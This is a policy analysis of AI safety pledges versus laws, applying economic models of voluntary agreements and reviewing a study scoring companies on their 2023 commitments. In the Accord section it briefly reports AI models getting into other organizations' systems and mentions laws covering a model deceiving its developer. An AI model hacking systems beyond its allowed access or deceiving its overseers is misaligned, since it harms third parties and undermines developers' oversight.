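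Critics expect the law will never pass, because a pledge lets legislators tell worried voters that somebody is already dealing with the problem. Soon after Biden announced the 2023 commitments, Ee and O’Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* left open whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation of AI". Economists have studied the same question for pollution, and their models suggest when a pledge is likely to lead to regulation and when it is likely to block it.

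### Pledges as trial runs

A pledge made before a law can show legislators which promises companies can keep, what keeping them costs and where the wording leaves gaps. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the 2023 commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action. A pledge may also prompt companies to work out technical details that a law could later adopt. Five days after the 2023 announcement, four of the signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose aims included standardized safety evaluations. Mascellino reported that the companies behind the Accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

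The Accord's audits could be a particularly useful experiment. Each company is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the Accord's text, much of which appears in Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also rely on private evaluators. If the Accord's auditors are lenient with the companies that hire them, Congress could learn this before it writes a similar arrangement into law.

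But Congress can learn only from results it sees, and under the Accord, the audit reports go to a committee of each company's board. The Accord also sets no date for deciding whether the trial has worked. A president who wanted a real trial could ask companies to publish the audits and could propose a bill to take effect when the pledge runs out. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that the country could not rely on voluntary testing indefinitely and would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

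### What the threat of a law is worth

A company might accept a costly pledge because it fears a costlier law. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Segerson and Miceli modeled this as a bargain between a regulator and a polluter. The model starts with what happens if the talks fail. The legislature then passes a law with some probability, *p*. If the law would cost the company *L*, its expected cost is *p* × *L*, and the company will accept any voluntary agreement that costs no more than this:

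cost of the pledge ≤ *p* × *L*

Suppose a law would cost an AI company $100 million. If the company thinks the law has a 30% chance of passing, it will agree to spend up to $30 million on voluntary measures. If it thinks the chance is 5%, the limit falls to $5 million. A company that bargains well will spend less.

The regulator, too, should refuse any pledge that is worse for society than taking its chances with the legislature. Suppose the law would bring benefits worth $300 million, or $200 million after the company's costs. A 30% chance of the law is then worth $60 million. If the company spends its $30 million on the most effective measures first, these might bring benefits worth $150 million, for a net gain of $120 million. Both sides prefer this to the gamble. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), which uses an earlier version of the model,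 found that some such agreement always exists when there is a single company. Voluntary effort generally rises with the likelihood of a law, and if the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the best level for society.

In this example the pledge is worth twice as much as a 30% chance of the law, but much less than the law itself. So two people who agree about everything in the pledge can disagree about whether to welcome it, if one thinks Congress was about to act and the other thinks it never would.

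The model is hard to reconcile with the idea of a pledge as a trial run for a law, because in the model the company spends money on the pledge to avoid the law. If signing cuts the chance of a $100 million law from 30% to 10%, the law's expected cost falls by $20 million, and the company will spend roughly that much on the pledge. If the law is just as likely after the pledge as before, signing saves the company nothing. Biden's officials called the 2023 commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules. Under the model, the companies therefore had little reason to promise anything expensive, though they might still have signed to please customers or to influence what the later law required.

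The threat of a law also has to last after the signing, or the company can keep the benefit and stop spending. Ideally the government would promise that no law will follow if companies keep their word, and that one will if they don't. A president can't promise either, because Congress and the states decide what laws to pass.

Lobbying can weaken the threat of a law before bargaining starts. If a company's lobbyists cut the chance of the law from 30% to 5%, the most it will offer falls from $30 million to $5 million. People who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations of 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the Accord, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million. Companies and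 their executives clearly have ways other than pledges to influence Washington, though these donations do not show that the donors got anything in return.

Pledges by several companies also face a free-rider problem, since a company that does not sign still benefits if the others' promises prevent a law. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely. However, Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modeled an industry that would be taxed unless it met a joint target, and found that some companies would still have a reason to take part. The Accord is somewhat similar, since Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. But neither company faces much threat of a law while Trump opposes legislation, so they may have stayed out for other reasons.

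### Forestalling a law

A company can also regulate itself before anyone starts bargaining, hoping that nobody will bother to demand a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this case. Its key assumption is that political campaigning takes ordinary people time and money, so companies can prevent a campaign by making it less worthwhile.

Suppose a law would give people protection worth $60 million, and campaigning for it would cost them $40 million. If they are sure to win, they will campaign and come out $20 million ahead. Now suppose companies voluntarily provide protection worth $25 million first. The law would then add only $35 million, less than the cost of the campaign, so people don't campaign. They are $5 million better off than if they had campaigned and won. The companies are better off too, if the voluntary measures cost them less than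 the law would have.

So forestalling a law can be good for the public, but it becomes harmful when people overrate the voluntary measures they get instead. If they believe the measures are worth $25 million but the true value is $5 million, they don't campaign and end up $15 million worse off than if they had. The public also loses if companies drop the measures once the campaigners have moved on. AI safety seems especially prone to both problems, because outsiders can rarely see what tests a company ran or what it found.

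Some evidence supports each half of the theory. Maxwell and colleagues used membership in conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to release less toxic waste. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the American Political Science Review, reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programs made voters, activists and government officials less keen on stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

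If people think about AI in the same way, the Accord should have reduced the demand for a law somewhat, but by less than if Microsoft and Amazon had signed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, before the Accord, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development. That poll gives a baseline for measuring the Accord's effect, but any later change could also come from the many other AI developments that autumn.

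*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) combines the two kinds of model. A company first takes some measures on its own, then bargains with a regulator, who can push for a law if the talks fail. Pushing takes effort, and the more the company has already done, the less the regulator has to gain from a law. The early measures therefore weaken the threat of a law, and the company gets an easier agreement. In this model, the early measures make society worse off if an agreement follows, but better off if the regulator can seek a law but not an agreement.

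Several signatories were already taking some of the Accord's steps before they signed, so this warning could apply to them. But the regulator in the model wants what is best for society and is willing to push Congress, whereas Trump was not pushing Congress for a safety law in the first place.

Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may use voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition makes a pollution tax impossible. This explanation may fit the Accord better. If so, political opposition explains both the pledge and the lack of a law, and dropping the pledge would not make a law more likely.

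A pledge can also do harm even if it doesn't block a law. Hansen (1997) found that voluntary agreements may raise companies' costs and leave society worse off, and that giving the legislature a veto over the agreements reduces this risk. Congress had no vote on either the 2023 commitments or the Accord.

### From the 2023 commitments to binding rules

We can now compare the 2023 commitments with later rules. Biden issued the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (White House, 2023) on October 30, three months after the first companies signed, and California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The table matches the promises with the closest provisions in the order and in SB 53.

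| Promise in 2023 | October 2023 order | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities, with outside help | Developers of the largest models had to report their test results to the government | Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators |
| Share information about risks | Developers had to tell the government about their largest training runs | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state |
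| Protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Developers had to report how they protected them | Large developers must publish how they secure them |
| Reward or help outsiders who find flaws | No duty on companies | No such duty, but the public can report critical incidents to the state |
| Mark AI-made images and sound | The Commerce Department had to study methods and write guidance | Nothing |
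| Publish what each model can and cannot do | No duty to publish | Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model |
| Research social risks, and use AI on major social problems | Tasks for federal agencies | No duty on companies |

The promises on testing and security came closest to becoming binding. Biden's 2023 executive order did not make companies run the tests they had promised, but it let the government see the results of those they ran. This addressed one of the pledge's main weaknesses until Trump revoked the order.

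SB 53 also fills a gap that Ee and O'Brien noticed in the 2023 text, which did not explain how test results should affect the decision to release a model. Large developers in California now have to describe how they consider their risk assessments when making that decision, though they can still decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

It is harder to tell whether the pledge caused any of this. When the White House announced the commitments in July 2023, it said it was already developing an executive order. The officials working on both would have had the same concerns, and would probably have put testing and security into the order even if no company had signed the pledge. The pledge may have made the order easier to accept, because companies could hardly object to reporting on tests they had publicly promised to run.

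At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks setting out how they would handle severe risks. California's SB 53 later made such frameworks a legal duty for all developers above a threshold. Legislators wrote in the bill's findings that major developers had already made the frameworks a voluntary best practice, but that not all of them were reporting enough to protect the public. This is good evidence for the trial-run view, although it concerns the Seoul promises more than the White House ones.

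The earlier pledges may also have made SB 53 less ambitious. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill that would have required safety measures whether or not companies had promised them. So legislators may find it easier to pass a law that copies a pledge, but such a law probably changes less at companies that already kept their promises.

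### Two measures against image abuse

The Biden White House and Congress both tried to reduce the spread of sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent. The White House issued a call to action in May 2024, cited in its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), and obtained promises from six organizations that September. The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025.

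| | 2024 commitments | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI | Anyone who knowingly publishes such images, and public websites and apps that mainly host users' posts |
| Duties | All six: obtain training data responsibly and guard it against abusive images. All but Common Crawl: test models to stop them from producing such images. Adobe, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI: remove nude images from training data where appropriate | Individuals: do not publish the images or threaten to. Platforms: remove them on a valid request and try to remove identical copies |
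| Deadlines | None | Criminal ban from May 19, 2025. Platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process, and must remove images within 48 hours of a request |
| Enforcement | No penalties of its own | Up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against platforms |

The statute is clearer than the pledge and carries penalties, but it mostly covers different conduct. The pledge mostly concerns how companies build models, while the statute concerns what people publish and what platforms leave online. A company that trained a model on abusive images could break the pledge without breaking this statute.

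Neither the pledge nor the law fully covered the Grok scandal. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made large numbers of sexualized images of real people and posted them on X. xAI had not signed the pledge, which dealt with what models produce. The law already made it a crime to publish many such images, but it did not yet require platforms to remove them on request.

Since May 19, 2026, the FTC has been able to treat a platform's failure to remove images as a violation of a trade rule, with civil penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation. It can also pursue nonprofit platforms, which are normally outside its reach. Victims cannot sue a platform under the act, so they depend on the agency to take up their complaints. Civil liberties groups worry that platforms with only 48 hours to check a complaint will take down lawful images to be safe. The removal duty is about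 six months old, so it is too early to know how common either problem will be.

The pledge did not stop Congress from acting, but it did not start the process either. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024, three months before the companies made their promises, and the House later passed it by 409 votes to 2. The victims were easy to sympathize with, the bill was narrow, Melania Trump campaigned for it and several large platforms supported it. Sponsors of a bill on frontier models have fewer of these advantages, so this bill's success should give them little reassurance.

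### September 29, 2026

Cruz and Klobuchar were also the senators negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in 2026. On the day of the Accord, Cruz blocked Mark Warner's competing bill for an AI Safety Board. The order of events does not support the account a critic of pledges could give, that the companies signed a promise and the Senate dropped the law.

The negotiations were in trouble well before then. On September 11, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go, though it was still the most likely route to a law that year. Four days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. Zuckerberg got the idea for the Accord only about a week before the signing. The talks had stalled by 4:43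 on the morning of September 29, when Everett and Gold (2026) published *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz, who said he was frustrated, told them that the senators still had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

Warner then took his own bill to the Senate floor, calling it "as pared down as possible". Besides creating the board and giving it early access to new models, the bill would have required frontier developers to put safety plans in place and to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The bill did not yet have a number. Warner sought unanimous consent, which usually works only for uncontroversial bills and was never likely to work for one creating a new regulator of the country's most valuable industry. Two of his other bills, on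 cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate at around the same time (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

Roll Call reported that Cruz complained about the board's powers and the patchwork of state laws, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". It did not list the Accord among his reasons for objecting. The next day he blocked a bill from his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz would very probably have objected to Warner's bill even without the White House lunch.

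The House gives critics of the Accord a better argument. Outside the White House that day, Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review, but he did not describe any legislation he wanted. A pledge could reduce the pressure for a law in this way, by giving legislators something to point to instead of a bill. But Johnson had shown little interest in AI legislation before, so the Accord may only have given him a new way to explain the same position.

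Other legislators wanted further action. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing before release in a Washington Post article published the same day. Brian Schatz wanted Congress to take up AI safety in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Warner promised to keep pushing his bill. Anthropic had signed the Accord but was still saying in October that Congress should act on the policies in its draft bill.

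## How precisely pledges and laws on AI safety are worded

Mascellino reported that the text of the Accord fits on one page, with a second page for the signatures. The EU AI Act has 113 articles. The laws are much more exact than the pledges about who must act, by when, and whom they must tell. But they are often no more exact about how safe a model has to be, and on a few points a pledge commits its signatories to more than a statute requires.

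### The 2023 commitments

Two of the eight commitments are about safety, two about security and four about public trust, as the Markkula Center's *Collaborative AI Governance Arrives at the White House* explains. In the first commitment, which is the most detailed, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of the models in scope. They listed dangers to look for, including help with biological weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves.

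The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its limitations and the safety tests they had run. Outsiders can check part of this promise without the company's help, because they can see whether a report was published.

Other commitments are worded so loosely that they are almost impossible to break. The companies said they would "work toward" sharing information about risks, "prioritize" research on harms to society, and build AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges". A company that ran one decent research project on bias could claim to have kept the second promise. Some of the firmer promises also contain loose phrases. In a passage quoted in the American National Standards Institute's *Leading AI Companies Sign US Government Commitment* (2023), the companies agreed to work with other firms and standards bodies "as appropriate" on marking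 AI-made images and sound, but each company decides what is appropriate.

The White House said the companies had chosen to "undertake immediately" eight commitments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*. But none of the commitments has a completion deadline.

### The Accord's four layers

The Accord deals less with which tests to run and more with who checks whom. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces or paraphrases most of the text, including its four layers:

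1. **Internal controls.** Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models behave as their developers want) during training and deployment. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal checking team.** This team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
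3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outside body assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers. It, too, makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The phrase about hacking is the most concrete in the document, and it obviously stems from earlier incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents, as Mascellino notes. The pledge goes further on hacking than California's SB 53, which requires developers to report only certain events that kill or injure someone, harm on a catastrophic scale, and cases where a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Developers would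 probably not have to report a model that broke into a company's servers during a test but hurt nobody.

Even so, another break-in would not clearly breach the Accord. Under the Accord, the companies should have controls meant to prevent hacking, so a signatory whose model hacked someone could reply that its controls were robust but failed this time.

The four layers resemble the way listed American companies check their accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors hires the outside auditor, and the law defines "independent". The auditor applies published standards, and shareholders can read the auditor's opinion. The Accord has a similar arrangement but lacks the definition, the standards and the published opinion. The missing definition matters at Meta, for example, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board. He told reporters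 that "all of our boards of directors" would "independently review" the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). A committee of Meta's board might be willing to overrule him, but the Accord gives no test for whether it is independent enough to do so.

### The three laws

**California's SB 53** applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also write, publish and follow a safety framework.

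**New York's RAISE Act**, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, banned large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended act drops the ban and closely follows California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports.

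**The EU AI Act** gives nearly every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe some duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, test whether it can be made to misbehave, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

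The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that explains these duties in far more detail. Signing is voluntary, but following the code is a recognized way for companies to show that they obey the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Amazon and Microsoft did not join the one-page American pledge, but Meta did.

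The table puts the same questions to each text. California and New York share a column because their laws are now so similar.

| | 2023 commitments | Accord | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The sixteen signatories | The six signatories | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on large ones | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with safety duties for those that pose systemic risk |
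| Threshold | Models stronger than any on the market (July 2023 text) or than the company's own best (September 2023 text) | None given | More than 10²⁶ operations in training. "Large" means revenue above $500 million a year | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a decision by the Commission |
| Main verb | "Commit to" | "Should" | "Shall" | "Shall" |
| Main duties | Test models, protect them, report on them and mark AI-made content | Set up four layers of controls and audits | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models and report incidents | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model |
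| Deadline | None | None | In force since January 2026 in California and from January 2027 in New York. Model reports are due by release, incident reports within 15 days or 72 hours | Since August 2025 for new models, and by August 2027 for older ones. Incident reports are due "without undue delay" |
| What companies publish | A report on each significant new model | Nothing | The framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | A summary of the training data |
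| Who receives reports | The public | A committee of the company's board | The public and a state office | The EU's AI Office |
| What counts as a breach | Not defined | Not defined | Missing a report, breaking the company's own framework or misleading the public | Failing to carry out any of the duties |

American drafters use "shall" for a duty and "should" for a recommendation. Some press accounts of the Accord blurred this difference. For instance, webindia123 printed a news agency report that the document "mandates" the four layers. The Accord is firmer at the end, where the signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The six companies have therefore made a promise, but the Accord's "should" is only advice to everyone else who trains frontier models.

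Mandatory wording doesn't help much if the duty is weak. Large developers in California "shall" publish a description of how they approach certain risks, but that is easier than hiring an auditor, which the Accord's signatories "should" do.

### Who is left out

Five of the Accord's six signatories, all but xAI, had also signed the 2023 commitments. The other eleven companies that signed the 2023 commitments did not sign the Accord, including Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, IBM and Cohere. Neither did any foreign developer, such as Mistral in France or DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Nvidia signed, though it mainly makes chips and trains models as a sideline.

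A statute doesn't need Microsoft's or Amazon's agreement, but it does need a line between the models it covers and those it doesn't. A common rule of thumb puts the computation used in training at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

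6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

This model is at six times the European threshold but well below the American one. Its developer would have to evaluate it for systemic risk before selling it in the EU, but would have no obligations under California's SB 53.

Revenue thresholds leave a different gap, because a startup with billions of dollars from investors but no product yet could train a model of any size without becoming a "large" developer. It would have to publish a basic report when it released the model and report any critical safety incidents, but would not need a safety framework. Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's model is, though it is easy to measure and legislators wanted to spare small firms the paperwork.

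An advantage of the Accord is that it gives no threshold, so a signatory can't escape it by stopping just short of 10²⁶ operations. But the signatory can still exempt a model by deciding that it isn't a "frontier" one, and nobody has the authority to overrule that decision.

The EU combines a numerical threshold with case-by-case judgment. Models above the threshold are presumed to be covered, but a company can argue that its model is safe, and the Commission can bring in a dangerous model below the threshold. This makes the threshold harder to exploit, but developers can't always be sure whether the rules apply to them.

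### How each text treats outside checks

Most people who worry about companies policing themselves want outside checks, and all five texts mention them in some form. A company might want to comply with each text while learning as little as possible from outsiders.

The 2023 commitments set no minimum for outside experts' time or access to a model. A company could hire a few experts for several days before a major release, and it could choose the experts and decide which versions of the model they saw. The company would have to describe its testing in a public report, but could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if it thought publishing them would be irresponsible.

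The Accord calls for an independent auditor, which makes it look tougher, but the auditor assesses the company's controls, not the model itself. The auditor only has to ask whether the controls are "operating as intended", in the wording that Free Press Journal printed, and the company decides what they are intended to do. If the company builds a filter to block 60% of dangerous questions about biology and the auditor finds that it blocks 60%, the filter is operating as intended, and the auditor doesn't have to ask whether 60% is enough.

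The company could also pick a friendly auditor, wait until after a model's release, and hold only one audit. The report would go to the board committee. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but the text doesn't require them to tell the public what an auditor found, or even who the auditor is.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they approach "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Read literally, this lets a company write that it uses outsiders when it sees fit. With each new model, the company must disclose the extent to which outsiders took part, but it may report that none did. An earlier draft would have required a yearly independent audit from 2030, but legislators removed this before passing the bill. The amended RAISE Act takes the same approach as the final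 text of SB 53.

The California company has still had to admit publicly that nobody from outside checked its model. Customers and journalists can ask why, and a false answer would break the law. Under the Accord, a company could skip outside checks without anyone noticing.

The articles of the EU AI Act require testing but let companies do it themselves. The stricter Code of Practice requires its signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. One is for a model similar to another that has already proved safe enough. The other is for a company that searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. For this search, the code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days. A company reluctant to bring in evaluators would try to use these exceptions, but it would have to justify doing so in a report to the AI Office.

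Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The EU's is the only one of the five texts that allows an outside examiner the company did not choose.

None of these texts guarantees a regular audit by someone the company did not pick. Even the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have let the largest developers choose among licensed evaluators.

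### Other ways to comply without changing much

None of the Accord's commitments has a deadline. A signatory that had not hired an auditor by December 2026, or even by 2028, could say it was still getting ready and would not have broken any term. By contrast, a company that releases a frontier model in California without the required report breaks the law on the day of release. Trump promised to name an overseer, who could set dates. But Rugaber and colleagues reported that he made this promise in a remark to journalists, and it is not one of the four layers.

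A company can also promise what it already does. OpenAI set up a safety and security committee of its board in 2024, two years before it signed up to the fourth layer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had used outside testers for years. Making a public promise may still make it more embarrassing for them to stop. But the parts of the Accord that require the most change from one signatory may require none from another, and nobody has published a list of what each company would have to change.

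SB 53 has a similar weakness, because large developers write their own frameworks. The law makes them follow what they write, which gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose one company promises four weeks of outside testing for every model, and a second promises "appropriate" testing. If both allow only three weeks, the first has broken the law and the second almost certainly has not. The first company's more specific promise therefore exposes it to more legal risk. It can lower that risk by rewriting its framework, as long as it publishes any significant change within 30 days and gives its reasons.

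This is probably the most serious flaw in the California approach. Legislators could fix it by setting a minimum for every framework, such as one outside test per model, but they would then have to decide what counts as a test, which is the kind of decision they were trying to leave to companies.

SB 53 also lets developers black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some of this is sensible, since a full account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen would be dangerous. But "trade secrets" could cover a great deal in an industry that treats most of its methods as secret. The law limits the damage by making companies tell readers what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the complete version for five years.

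Another provision requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses, so a company could presumably choose to report only once a year.

### Whether vague wording is useful

Defenders of the pledges can reply that nobody yet knows how to write exact rules for AI safety. The 2023 commitments call model evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry", which was true then and still largely is. The Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve, so they can argue that loose wording lets them apply what they learn.

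Some of the vagueness is defensible because experts disagree about how to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and about how much risk is acceptable. A one-page text could not have settled either question, and giving a confident wrong answer would have been worse than leaving it open.

The Accord doesn't set a date for the first audit, say how often audits should happen, or require companies to publish the auditor's name. It also doesn't bar auditors from earning most of their income from one client. Immature standards can't explain these omissions, because such rules require no scientific progress and accountants worked out similar ones long ago. Haste might explain them, since the text took about a week to write, and so might the signatories' preferences, since they helped write it.

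The laws are vague too. The EU AI Act requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity, and New York's original ban turned on the word "unreasonable". The important difference is who gets to interpret the words. If a company and the Commission disagree about what is adequate, the Commission can make a decision and the company can challenge it in court. Over time, the decisions give the word a clearer meaning. American courts have done this with "reasonable" care in accident cases for well over a century. If a signatory of the Accord decides that its controls are "robust", nobody has the job of deciding whether it is right. (A pledge can come before a court if a regulator claims that a company misled the public, but a vague promise makes such a case harder to prove.)

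Vague wording is therefore less of a problem in a law than in a pledge, as long as somebody enforces the law. Even then, companies may be unsure for years what the law requires, and may do more or less than they need to, depending on how cautious they are.

Vague wording is also easier to defend as temporary if there is a plan to end it. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The European Commission can change its computing threshold without a new act of the EU legislature, and the Code of Practice provides for regular reviews. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet, but the text gives no date for a standard and doesn't specify whether anyone else will see it.

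## Whether AI companies have done what they promised

Loose wording makes it hard to say whether a company has kept a promise, but a few people have tried. In the most thorough attempt so far, Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average company earned about half the available points. Nobody has scored companies on the Accord or on California's SB 53 in the same way, so the evidence about those consists of announcements, allegations and one large lawsuit.

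### Turning promises into scores

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, and based each one on a phrase in the text. The promise about red-teaming became three indicators: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the tests cover all the dangers listed in the commitments. They scored 16 companies on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores.

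The researchers read the companies' own blog posts, technical reports, policies and bug-bounty rules, and used an AI search tool to find more. They ignored leaks and press reports. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence, so it got zero where it had published nothing. Two researchers separately scored every pair, and the whole team discussed their disagreements.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 76%, but two people who awarded points at random, each to about half of the pairs, would agree about half of the time. Wang and colleagues say the vague wording of the commitments caused many of the disagreements.

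In the third commitment, on protecting model weights, the companies promised "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal a model. The researchers turned this phrase into an indicator by asking whether each company had published evidence of such a program. Anthropic received the point because its safety policy mentioned an insider-risk program. Amazon had described how its cloud service secures model weights, but it received no point because the researchers found nothing about insider threats to its own Nova models.

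This point was worth a third of a company's score on weight security and a thirtieth of its total. Nobody checked whether Anthropic's program was "robust" or had ever caught anyone. Amazon may have a better program that it doesn't discuss publicly.

### Who scored well, and on what

OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The published summary by Wang and colleagues gives an average of 52%. The table shows the average for each commitment.

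| Commitment | Average score | Behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made images and sound | 92% | Fourteen companies got full marks, eight of them because they make no such models |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All sixteen described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Research social risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority |
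| Share information about risks | 53% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered all the listed dangers |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
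| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The last figure depends on Palantir, a data analysis company. It is among the eleven companies with zero in the study's summary, but it has full marks in the detailed scores. If the detailed scores are right, the average for weight security is 23% and ten companies scored zero. This discrepancy probably also explains most of the gap between the 52% average in the summary and the 53% in the results section. Either way, the companies did worse on security than on anything else.

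The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Apple, which signed in July 2024, had only five months to publish anything before the researchers stopped counting. Lack of time does not explain the September group's lower average, since those companies had more than 15 months and signed only two months after the first group.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the first group's ordinary business. This seems right, since the six top scorers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Several of the others don't really develop frontier models, so it made little sense to ask them to protect model weights. But if companies' existing business explains so much of the difference between their scores, they might have earned much of those scores without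 signing anything.

### What a company publishes and what it does

The study measures what companies disclose, and a company can keep a promise without disclosing that it did. How much we can infer from nondisclosure depends on the promise. A company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its model weights, because the details might help a thief. So the 17% average for weight security, though the lowest, is weak evidence that companies broke that promise.

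The 34% for rewarding outsiders is more worrying. A bug bounty, which pays people who find and report flaws, works only if those people know about it, so if a determined search finds no bounty, there probably isn't one.

Public reporting is the only commitment that requires companies to publish, so a company can break it by not publishing a report. Anthropic was the only company to earn all seven points. Even OpenAI missed two, one for describing its model's limitations and one for explaining the model's appropriate uses. Some of the others may have had less to report, since the September 2023 wording covered only models more powerful than the company's previous best.

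Companies can also score well while behaving badly. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but a whistleblower told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed internal tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Transformer repeated this account in July 2024. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded such reports to treat companies equally. They also gave credit for a good step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for instance, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

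Some companies' scores are also inflated by points for measures that didn't apply to them. Anthropic made no image or audio models, so it automatically received all four points for marking such content. Without those four indicators, it would have 20 points out of 26, or 77%.

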